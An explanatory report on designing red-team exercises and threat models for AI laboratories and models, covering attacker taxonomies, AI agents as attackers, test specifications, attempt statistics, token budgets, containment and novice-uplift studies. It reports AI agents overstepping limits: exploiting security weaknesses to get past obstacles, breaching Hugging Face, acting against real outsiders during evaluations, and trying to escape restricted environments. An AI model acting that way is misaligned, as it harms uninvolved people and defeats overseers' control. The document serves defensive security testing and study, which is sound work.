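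Giving the attacker more knowledge doesn't make a test more realistic, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attacks computed from a model's internals usually need full access, which most commercial systems don't provide. They found that simple methods often work as well or better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled an AI system for detecting fraudulent sites, where the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. A white-box test is useful for estimating the worst case, but a developer worried about ordinary criminals may learn more from a black-box test that allows many attempts.

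### Three schemes for putting the parts together

Microsoft's scheme, which has slots for system, actor, methods, weakness and impact, has had the most reported use of the three compared here. By October 2024 the company's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Because the scheme describes whole systems and allows for innocent users, it suits a company that sells many kinds of software. But the published case studies describe the actor in a word or two, such as "scammer" or "adversarial user", and leave out the actor's budget, team and deadline.

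Verma and colleagues organise attacks by where the attacker enters the model's life cycle, from training to everyday use. Their five entry points run from the least access to the most. The first is the box where a user types. The second is the programming interface, along with similar models the attacker can practise on. The third is outside material that the model reads, such as web pages and databases. The last two cover the model's internals and its training. They divide goals into four kinds:

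- Confidentiality attacks steal the developer's property, such as weights or hidden instructions.
- Privacy attacks extract personal or other confidential data.
- Integrity attacks make the model produce harmful or false output.
- Availability attacks slow the service down or block it.

Their survey explicitly leaves out ordinary cybersecurity exploits and malware hidden on AI development platforms. It covers attempts to reconstruct a model by querying it, but a laboratory that used only this scheme would not account for an attacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights, which is RAND's main concern.

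ATLAS describes what attackers do. Its 2026.07 release has 16 tactics, or stages of an attack, such as gathering information, getting in and stealing data. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two concern gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. Each tactic includes more specific techniques, which are labelled by the kind of system they affect and by their maturity ("Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized"). An organiser with a small budget can start with the techniques marked "Realized".

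| Module | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Verma and colleagues | MITRE's ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Starting access | Appears as a step in the attack | Five ordered entry points | Appears as a stage of the attack |
| Goal | A specific impact | Four general kinds | Implied by the last stages, such as theft or disruption |
| Target component | The whole system and its weakness | A point in the model's life cycle | A broad type of system |
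| Methods | Down to the steps needed to repeat the attack | Grouped by entry point | A detailed catalogue |

None of the three grades the attacker's resources. Verma and colleagues come closest, with examples that range from a hobbyist to a state. They judge that attacks on a model's internals are more likely to come from insiders or states, which fits closed models better than open ones, since anyone can download open weights.

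Zhang's matrix and RAND's grades have nearly the opposite gap. They describe resources in detail but mostly leave out the system under attack. An author can combine these schemes by taking the attacker from a profile in Zhang's matrix, the access from one of Verma and colleagues' entry points, and the system and the harm from Microsoft's scheme. ATLAS could then supply a list of techniques to try. Someone would still need to check that the combination is coherent. For example, a team with a week and no knowledge of machine learning is unlikely to attack the training method.

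### When the attacker is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *AI Security Priorities* ranks its most cost-effective projects, and the fifth is to study how AI systems could attack the computers that host them. A disgruntled employee might direct the agent, or criminals or another AI system might gain influence over it from outside. Most of this work would also help if an agent behaved like an attacker with nobody directing it.

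The ranking rests on the judgment of a small group of experts, including 14 who attended a workshop. Several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from the agenda's recommendations. But there are now real cases. ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

If a person directs the agent, the ordinary profile still works, because the person has a budget, a deadline and a level of skill, and the agent is part of their infrastructure. If nobody directs it, or if a laboratory wants to know what its own agents could do, the profile needs other attributes in place of the human ones.

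Headcount becomes the number of copies running at once. *AI Security Priorities* notes that agents can coordinate with copies of themselves and run thousands of probes in parallel without tiring. But extra copies mainly let an agent search more places, and they are a poor substitute for a varied team. Suppose an attack needs a rare skill that each of ten people independently has a 30% chance of possessing. The chance that at least one of them has it is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). If a model has a 30% chance of having the skill, ten copies of it together still have only a 30% chance.

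When the attacker is an AI agent, time is measured by the number of actions it can take before it finishes or somebody stops it, because a deadline in days means little for an attacker that works at machine speed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, for instance, sends a request, reads the reply, adjusts and tries again, making far more attempts than people could by hand.

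Longer tasks create more risk even when nobody has asked for an attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It also reports that OpenAI paused internal access to one long-running model after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious breach, a task of 100 actions would include at least one breach about 1% of the time, and a task of 10,000 actions about 63% of the time.

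When the attacker is an AI agent, the main financial resource is computing power. An outside attacker still has to pay for it, but an agent inside a laboratory already runs on the laboratory's machines and can use as much as the laboratory allows. The agent's domain knowledge depends on the model, and every copy has the same amount. Its infrastructure consists of its tools, permissions and network connections, which the laboratory can set directly.

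An agent also lacks a body, so it can't plug in a device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password from a notebook unless it persuades a person to help. Without that help, it can't use some of the methods that make human insiders dangerous.

An AI agent only partly fits the "insider" grade of access. It may have broad permissions inside a private network, as an employee does, but it can also act on the scale of a large outside group, which overwhelms investigators used to watching a few suspicious employees. *AI Security Priorities* points out that security programmes usually assume either many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with many, whereas a laboratory full of agents has many users with many permissions.

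The goal module changes as well. *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited security weaknesses to get past obstacles. In such a case there is no motive to describe, so a test designer would do better to specify the agent's task and the obstacle in its way, much as Microsoft's scheme handles an innocent user.

OpenAI has begun using agents to play this attacker. In September 2026 a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published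 that November, describes testing the company's containment continuously with teams of its strongest models.

This solves a problem in most red-teaming, where the testers are weaker than the attacker or different from it. Here the tester can be the same model as the attacker, with the same tools and as many copies. But the model may overlook the same flaws when it tests the defences as when it attacks them, which is harmless until a stronger model finds them. The test also depends on the model making a real effort to get out.

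Adding other testers would reduce both problems. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The review came before the autumn exercise, so it can't show whether OpenAI's agents would have missed the same weaknesses.

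A usable profile of an AI attacker would state the model and version, the number of copies, the limit on actions or computing power, the tools and permissions, and whether the agent can talk to people. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a common core for such threat models, with additions for particular organisations and regular revision. Revision matters more for AI attackers than for human ones, because an agent's profile can be out of date as soon as the laboratory trains its next model, while a profile of ten experienced criminals may stay accurate for years.

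## Turning a tier into the rules of an exercise

Under RAND's OC3 grade, a red team imitates about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The grade doesn't specify whether the testers may phone an employee and pretend to be from the IT department, or what should happen if a guard catches one of them in the server room. An exercise specification settles such questions by fixing the red team's staffing, time, budget, starting access, permissions and success criteria. It should also state what the laboratory must do with the results.

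*AI Security Priorities* proposes writing specifications for the hardest security tests of AI laboratories and ranks this project second for cost-effectiveness. It lists what a specification should cover but leaves most of the values unspecified. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding rules, including numerical values, for tests in which professional testers attack the live systems of large European banks, exchanges and insurers. A laboratory can borrow the regulation's structure more safely than its values, which the Commission chose for finance.

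Irregular's commercial interest in the agenda includes this project. The authors disclose that the red-teaming specifications are among the recommendations that could enlarge the company's market, and two of the authors are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the ranking, although RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias from this source. The project's high rank therefore deserves some caution. The list of fields is less of a concern because the European rules cover most of the same fields.

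### Team, time and money

The European rules require an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, so the minimum effort is 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 person-years. An OC3 team of ten working for four months would put in 3.3 person-years, nearly five times as much. A laboratory that bought only the legal minimum for a bank would therefore be testing itself against a much smaller effort than OC3.

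The total doesn't show whether the team has the right skills. *AI Security Priorities* says testers should understand both ordinary security and AI systems, because a traditional team may overlook the servers that run the model, the training process, the controls on training data and saved copies of the model, and the laboratory's internal AI tools. The European rules call for CVs, at least five references and a combined record of five earlier assignments. This evidence of experience is easy to check, but it doesn't show how well the testers did the work.

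Matching the attacker's budget is hard because RAND's $1 million excludes the infrastructure that an OC3 group already owns, which a hired team may have to build or rent. Staffing can also use up the budget. If each tester costs $300,000 a year, the whole $1 million covers 3.3 person-years and leaves nothing for tools. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends stating the person-years of expertise and the operating budget separately.

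A team on a fixed fee can earn it by doing the minimum the contract requires, so the agenda suggests financial and reputational rewards for thorough work. It also suggests using different strategies in successive exercises, because repeating an earlier attack mostly tests the fixes made in response to it.

### Giving a small team a state's advantages

According to *AI Security Priorities*, laboratories can generally buy red-teaming at the level of OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. The agenda includes no survey of providers to support this. The claim is still plausible, because it is hard to see who would sell or buy a service on that scale, and because Irregular is conceding a limit of its own product.

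Organisers usually make up for having a smaller team by giving it what the stronger attacker would obtain anyway. A state might spend a year recruiting an engineer, so the organiser gives the testers an engineer's login on the first day. For OC5 exercises, the agenda suggests giving testers insider credentials, the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to buildings, and full knowledge of how the systems work. The testers can then spend all their time on the remaining defences.

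This works because a theft usually takes several steps. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of obtaining an engineer's login and, once it has one, a 50% chance of reaching the weights, which makes its overall chance 40%. An exercise that starts with the login tests only the second step. If the testers reach the weights, the laboratory learns that it could lose them through one stolen password or one disloyal employee. It still has to estimate separately how likely a state is to obtain a login, or assume that the state will.

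The European rules use a variation called a "leg-up". The testers start as outsiders, and a small team inside the firm gives them information or access if they get stuck and have no reasonable alternative. The testers plan possible leg-ups in advance. If they fail to get in for five weeks and then receive a login, the exercise tests the firm's outer defences as well as its inner ones, but leaves less time for the inner ones. The report should therefore list every leg-up and its date.

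Neither method gives the testers an OC5 attacker's skill. They still attack the inner defences with techniques they know, while RAND expects OC5 attackers to be years ahead of published research. The organiser can grant access as if a secret technique had worked, but only by routes the organiser has thought of. A small team also can't pursue hundreds of routes at once or wait two years for a contractor to make a mistake. A private company can't lawfully intercept communications, compel a supplier to cooperate or tamper with hardware before delivery.

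The exercise is harder on the laboratory than a real attack in one respect, because the organiser gives the testers a login. A real attacker would have to steal one or recruit an engineer, which may leave traces that the defenders could notice, such as a strange phone call. A laboratory that passes can fairly claim to have resisted ten testers with an engineer's login for four months, but not to have resisted OC5.

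### Permissions and secrecy

*AI Security Priorities* says specifications should state which attack methods the testers may use, including running malicious code, tricking staff, using real or simulated spies and testing physical security. It warns that organisations often restrict these permissions, which can make a test fail or give false comfort.

Some restrictions are unavoidable when testing live systems. The European rules forbid testers to destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes, deliberately interrupt critical services, attack systems outside the agreed scope or disclose the results without permission. Afterwards, testers must remove their malware and hidden entry points and securely delete any passwords they captured. They must also carry insurance against their misconduct and negligence.

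A laboratory can't authorize attacks on things it doesn't own, such as a supplier's network or an employee's home computer, but real attackers may use them. The specification should therefore list the excluded routes next to the permitted ones, so that readers don't take a clean result as evidence that the excluded ones are secure.

The organiser also has to decide who on the defending side will know about the test. Under the European rules, the firm doesn't tell its security staff. Only a small control team, the firm's management body, the testers, a separate company that researches likely attackers, and the supervising authority know, and they use a code name where possible. The European Commission explains that security staff who knew would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. If an employee notices the attack, the control team keeps the response from escalating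 and proposes a way to continue in secret.

*AI Security Priorities* calls for specifications to state when testers should work without the security team's knowledge, but leaves the choice open. It depends on the purpose of the test. A covert test shows whether staff notice an intruder, while an open one will probably find more flaws per week because the testers don't have to hide and can ask engineers how things work. Covert tests at an AI laboratory carry an added risk because staff who think a theft is under way may shut down an expensive training run, so the control team needs someone with the authority to stop them.

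### Success, near misses and repairs

The European rules call the testers' objectives "flags". For theft of weights, a good flag is a copy, outside the laboratory, of a dummy file with the same protection and size as the real weights. Copying the real weights would create the risk that the exercise is about. The size matters because one of RAND's defences is to limit how fast data can leave, and a small file might get out even if terabytes could not.

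Intermediate flags, such as reaching the internal network or getting administrator rights, are useful too. With only a final flag, the laboratory couldn't distinguish a team that never got in from one that ran out of time a day before it would have succeeded. The specification should also require a record of when the defenders first noticed each step.

Testers often find a weakness that they can't exploit before the exercise ends. *AI Security Priorities* calls for specifications to cover these cases but doesn't give a rule. One sensible rule is for the testers to write down what they lacked. If they needed another month, a more patient attacker would succeed, and the laboratory should repair the flaw as if the testers had exploited it. If they needed a state's power to compel a supplier, a laboratory worried only about OC3 could accept the risk. Under the European rules, testers and defenders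 work together after the covert phase on the weaknesses found and, where relevant, on issues that the testers couldn't test earlier.

The agenda suggests setting repair deadlines by severity, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, then retesting to check that the repair works. It also recommends setting criteria for when a string of findings requires a redesign instead of more patches. As the agenda notes, a specification can't enforce any of this, but a laboratory that accepts the deadlines beforehand will find it harder to dispute them later.

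The European timetable is much slower. The testers have four weeks from the end of the attack to write their report, and the defenders have ten. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. If everyone uses the full time, the plan arrives at least 18 weeks after the attack ended. It must give each flaw's root cause, the people responsible for the repair and the firm's proposed completion date. A firm can repair urgent flaws sooner, but a laboratory that copied only the European deadlines could leave a known route to its weights open for months.

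### How many attempts are enough

The number of attempts can decide the result of a safeguard test, as with pass@5 and pass@100, so the specification should set that number. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 5 attempts will succeed 4.9% of the time, and at least one of 100 will succeed 63% of the time. At that rate, testers who make 5 attempts to imitate an attacker who would make 100 will usually report that the safeguards held, even though the attacker would probably have got past them.

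When every attempt fails, the testers can put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. So after 300 straight failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

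A success rate of 1% still gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row. In general, they need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker will make.

A security exercise is closer to a single attempt by a whole team. With *n* equal to 1, the 3/*n* approximation breaks down, and the exact upper limit is 95%. One clean exercise is therefore statistically compatible with a laboratory that would lose its weights to 19 teams out of 20. Two more clean exercises would lower the limit only to 63%. Better evidence comes from details such as how many routes the testers tried, how far they got and how soon somebody noticed.

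These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers adapt, which breaks both assumptions. If each failure teaches an attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, an attacker who starts at 1% has a better than 99% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 63% if the chance stayed at 1%. Attackers also share methods, and once one is published, others may almost always succeed on their first attempt.

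Attempts can also be too similar. A tester who repeats one trick 300 times learns little more than one who tries it a few times, since the trick may fail for the same reason every time. The limit of 3/*n* applies to the mix of methods the testers used against the defences in place at the time, but an attacker can choose another method.

### Designing a safeguard test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends that developers start with a requirement for their safeguards. If a usage rule forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks, for example, the safeguards must prevent them from using the model to do so. The requirement should preferably also state which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and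 decides whether all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least review it.

The list of safeguards helps define the scope of a test. AISI distinguishes safeguards that keep attackers out of the system, those that stop attackers already using it, and those that keep the first two kinds effective over time. Testers who receive working accounts examine only the second kind. A single test also does not show whether the developer will notice and block a new attack method next month.

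AISI's guidance doesn't specify the size or skill of the test team. Zhang fills part of this gap by linking each attribute of an attacker to a choice the test designer must make. He is mainly concerned with tests of dangerous capabilities, but most of the choices also arise in safeguard testing.

| Attribute | What the designer should set |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | How hard the testers push the model, from ordinary prompts to retraining it and building tools around it |
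| Prior domain knowledge | Which parts of the task the testers get for free, because the attacker could already do them |
| Organizational capacity | The number of people, their roles and the number of sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | The software, tools and equipment, with a reason why they match the attacker's tier |
| Financial capacity | How much the test may spend |
| Time horizon | The hours of work, with extra time to get used to the test environment |

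The row on prior knowledge uses the same idea as the engineer's login. If the attacker is a trained microbiologist, a test that assumes no prior knowledge may fail at an elementary step that a microbiologist could do without help. For this kind of attacker, Zhang suggests supplying such steps in advance and recruiting people with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. The organiser has to choose the hints carefully, because someone who knows the answer can easily reveal more than the attacker would know.

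Zhang also wants developers to commit to these choices before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguards fail against a patient attacker could decide afterwards that such attackers were never in scope.

Some tests now measure the attacker's effort instead of just counting successes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The comparison covers certain kinds of harmful request, and AISI adds that safeguards vary in quality between models. The ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the first model took. If it took ten minutes, the second took less than seven hours, which a determined beginner might spend, but if it took a week, the second took most of a year.

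Effort is a useful measure because a developer can combine it with a profile. AISI describes how a hypothetical developer could test its safeguards separately, estimate how much they would slow down an attacker together, and use the result in a model of how much misuse they would prevent. If getting past the safeguards takes an attacker three months of work, they should stop someone in Zhang's T3 tier, who gives up within a month, but may not stop someone in T5. This assumes the attacker has to do the work personally and can't copy a published method.

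### Setting a token budget

When an AI agent carries out the attack, much of the effort consists of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A test normally stops the agent after a fixed budget of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed each run up to 50 million tokens, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million.

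The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little under five doublings, so each one adds about five percentage points. A developer with a 20% threshold would find the model below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. An attacker in Zhang's lowest money tier, with less than $1,000, could afford close to a hundred average runs. A designer who gives the "low-resourced" attacker one short run greatly underestimates what that budget buys.

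A larger budget can also make up for a lack of skill. AISI tested seven models on two practice networks and found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget required no particular technical skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish a practice attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. These tests measured what models can do, not whether safeguards would stop a customer from asking them to do it.

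More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, apparently because the model was using them unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that the effect on Cybench varied a lot between models. It warns against reading too much into one model's near-zero gain, because the original run had a low limit and left little to measure. AISI's results levelled off on a set of healthcare questions, and the institute thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

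These findings are compatible, since doubling a budget is a much smaller change than multiplying it by twenty, and the studies used different models. A designer can't know in advance how the model under test will respond to a larger budget, so it is better to try several budgets and report whether the success rate was still rising at the largest one, in which case the score is only a lower limit.

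The specification should also state how the agent may divide its tokens. Fifty million tokens could cover one long run, in which the agent can correct its mistakes, or twenty short ones, any of which might succeed by chance. *CT0* (2026), like Chouldechova and colleagues, warns against comparing the best of many attempts with a single one. The wording of one AISI result avoids this problem. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its test.

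### Keeping the test inside its boundaries

In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The victims had not agreed to take part, and a test's organiser can't agree for them.

A human tester who signs a contract knows which company to attack and can face a lawsuit for attacking another. An AI agent may treat any computer it can reach as part of the exercise. If one run in 1,000 ends with an attack on an outsider, a test with 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of at least one such attack.

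The specification should therefore cover containment as well as permissions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends isolated test environments with strict limits on outside access, harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and controls on dangerous output. The network should block every destination the organiser hasn't approved, because a written instruction to stay in scope isn't enough. Somebody should watch the runs and have the power to stop them, and the rules should name the person who will warn outsiders if something escapes.

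Isolation makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could download tools or look up a flaw. The organiser can copy useful public material into the test environment beforehand, and the report should list what the agent couldn't reach.

### Two specifications side by side

The table sets out two invented exercises. The first imitates a group of OC3 outsiders who want a laboratory's weights. In the second, the beginner from the invented library of profiles wants a public chatbot's help with a break-in. The beginner has no relevant knowledge, less than $1,000 and up to a month.

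| Field | OC3 group after model weights | Novice misusing a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Ten professionals, including two who know AI infrastructure | Thirty adults with no security training, each working alone |
| Time | 16 weeks of active attack, after 4 weeks of research | 20 hours each within four weeks, after a practice session |
| Budget | $1 million, plus the cost of matching the group's existing infrastructure | Up to $1,000 each |
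| Starting access | None; an ordinary employee's login if the team is still outside after 6 weeks | An ordinary account, and two replacements after bans |
| Attempts | One exercise, with a log of every route tried | Up to 100 conversations each |
| Permissions | Deceiving staff, malware with a shut-off date, entering buildings; no attacks on suppliers | Any request to the chatbot and any public guide |
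| Who knows | A control team of four and the management board | The organisers, but not the staff who monitor accounts |
| Success | A dummy file the size of the weights leaves the network | The tester breaks into a practice computer with help that the safeguards should have blocked |
| Near misses | A list of unexploited flaws and what the team lacked | Partial answers, graded by two specialists |
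| Repairs | Two weeks for urgent flaws, four for high-priority ones, then a retest | The same deadlines, then a retest with new people |
| Containment | A 24-hour contact who can halt the attack; full removal of malware | A practice computer with no route to other machines |

At 40 hours a week, the first exercise takes 160 person-weeks of active work and the second takes about 15. But the second supports better statistics because it has 30 separate attackers instead of one team.

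Suppose all 30 novices fail. The organiser could count 3,000 failed conversations, which gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate per conversation, or about 9.5% for a real novice who tries 100 times. Counting the 30 people who failed gives the same 9.5%. Counting people is safer because it doesn't require one person's conversations to be independent of each other. It still requires the testers to resemble real novices. Frontier Model Forum notes that a well-run experiment removes some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Here the organiser has chosen the goal and supplied the target, so the testers may have an easier time than real novices. But they may also care less about succeeding.

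Even a 9.5% chance may be too high for an attacker as common as this one. If 1,000 real novices tried, about 95 could succeed. To get the limit below 1%, the organiser would need about 300 testers to try and all fail.

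## Whether tiers still predict what an attacker with AI can do

A tier describes an attacker's skill and resources, and people use it to infer what the attacker can do. That inference becomes less reliable if an AI model can supply some of the skill. The beginner in the invented library has no knowledge of hacking and less than $1,000, so a test designer would normally assume that they can't hack into a well-run company. But Zhang grades domain knowledge without counting help from AI, and the beginner may subscribe to a model that can supply a lot of hacking knowledge.

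AI could change the level of ability that a tier implies, the order of the tiers, or both. On a ten-point scale of ability, a beginner might score 2 and an expert 7. If a model adds two points for everyone, they score 4 and 9. The expert is still ahead, but a defence that stops attackers only up to level 3 now fails against beginners. If the model does the whole job at level 6 for anyone who asks, the scores are 6 and 7, and the tiers hardly distinguish them. If the model mostly helps people who can spot its mistakes, the scores might be 3 and 10, and the tiers matter more than before.

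The evidence on which of these is happening comes from records of real misuse, mostly in hacking, and from experiments, mostly in biology.

### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a longer version in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned for the same reason if there was too little detail to show which methods the account holder was using.

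The team summarized each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Most of these people were preparing attacks. Of the 832, 560 used Anthropic's model Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for "lateral movement", which means moving deeper into a network after breaking in.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues used addition so that someone who builds working malware still gets a high score when no victim is known. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

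The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The actors' skill made little difference to the range of techniques they used. Anthropic reports that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill was also only weakly related to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

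This suggests that skill is now a poor guide to what people ask a model to do, but the result is much weaker evidence about what they can achieve. A novice and an expert might each ask for help with 16 techniques, and the novice might fail at all of them. Errors in judging skill would also weaken the correlation, and Guru and colleagues don't report how reliably they can judge a stranger's skill from an account.

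### What banned accounts can't show

The study sampled only accounts that were caught and banned. If skilled attackers hide their most dangerous work well, this sample will make skill look less important than it is.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 50 of 100 skilled attackers use a model for dangerous work inside a victim's network, compared with 20 of 100 unskilled attackers. The company bans half of the unskilled attackers, whatever they are doing. It bans 40% of the skilled attackers who do less dangerous work, but only 10% of those who do dangerous work. The banned accounts then include 25 skilled attackers, 5 of whom did dangerous work, and 50 unskilled attackers, 10 of whom did. The rate is 20% in both groups, so skill appears to make no difference, even though the skilled attackers were two and a half times as likely to do dangerous work.

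The study also can't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and they may give up little capability by not using a closed one. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its best closed models on practical biology questions.

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% may also have causes other than a change in attackers. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, riskier accounts would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. (The odds rose from 0.335/0.665, or 0.50, to 0.561/0.439, or 1.28.) That would be a big change in one year, so at least some of the rise is probably real. Part of it could still come from the models, because the score includes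 the model's contribution, and a better model contributes more to the same harmful request.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a desk

Experiments don't depend on which attackers get caught, because the researchers choose who can use a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using safe substitutes. The only training they received was in safety.

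*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on work that people can do at a computer. The lead author is not the Zhang who designed the six-attribute matrix. The researchers were mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds |
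| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of written and programming tasks |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Result with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Result with internet only | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

The laboratory result is 4 people out of 77 with models and 5 out of 76 without, a difference too small to mean much. In the desk study, people with models were "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with models by the odds without them. Going by the rounded percentages, accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15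 to 30 minutes per question.

### How both results can be right

To finish a laboratory task, someone needs a workable plan and the ability to carry it out. A model may help a lot with the plan but very little with carrying it out.

Suppose that after eight weeks, 80% of people with only the internet and 95% of people with a model have a workable plan, and that 7% of those with a plan in either group can carry it out. Then 5.6% of the first group and about 6.7% of the second will finish. In groups of 76, that is roughly four people against five, a difference too small to detect in a trial of this size. If the researchers had instead collected written plans on the second day, when most of the internet group was still searching, they might have found a large effect.

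Some details of the trials fit this explanation. For one set of virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the most important research paper, and the group with models did no better (0.53) than the group without them (0.58). This suggests that much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from finding information, although the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and some models refused to help. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text.

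The models also made planning mistakes. For one laboratory task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and materials for joining them. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner, but the models often suggested the wrong items, so these participants requested the correct ones about as often as everyone else.

The laboratory trial also leaves open the possibility that models helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore just about compatible with models making success two and a half times as likely,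 but not ten times.

### Newer models

Both trials used mid-2025 models. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored higher on three of the organisation's four knowledge tests than any model it had previously tested. Repeating either trial with a newer model might therefore show a larger effect.

High scores on troubleshooting questions don't guarantee that a model will help novices with laboratory work. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in early 2025. Novices in the trial with access to o3 still didn't complete the core tasks more often than the control group.

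The newest trial found for this comparison was small and tested only planning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two models used by novices. It reports no statistically significant difference between them, and the company concludes that neither gives material uplift. This is weak evidence, because a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect and Reflection AI was testing its own model before publishing the weights.

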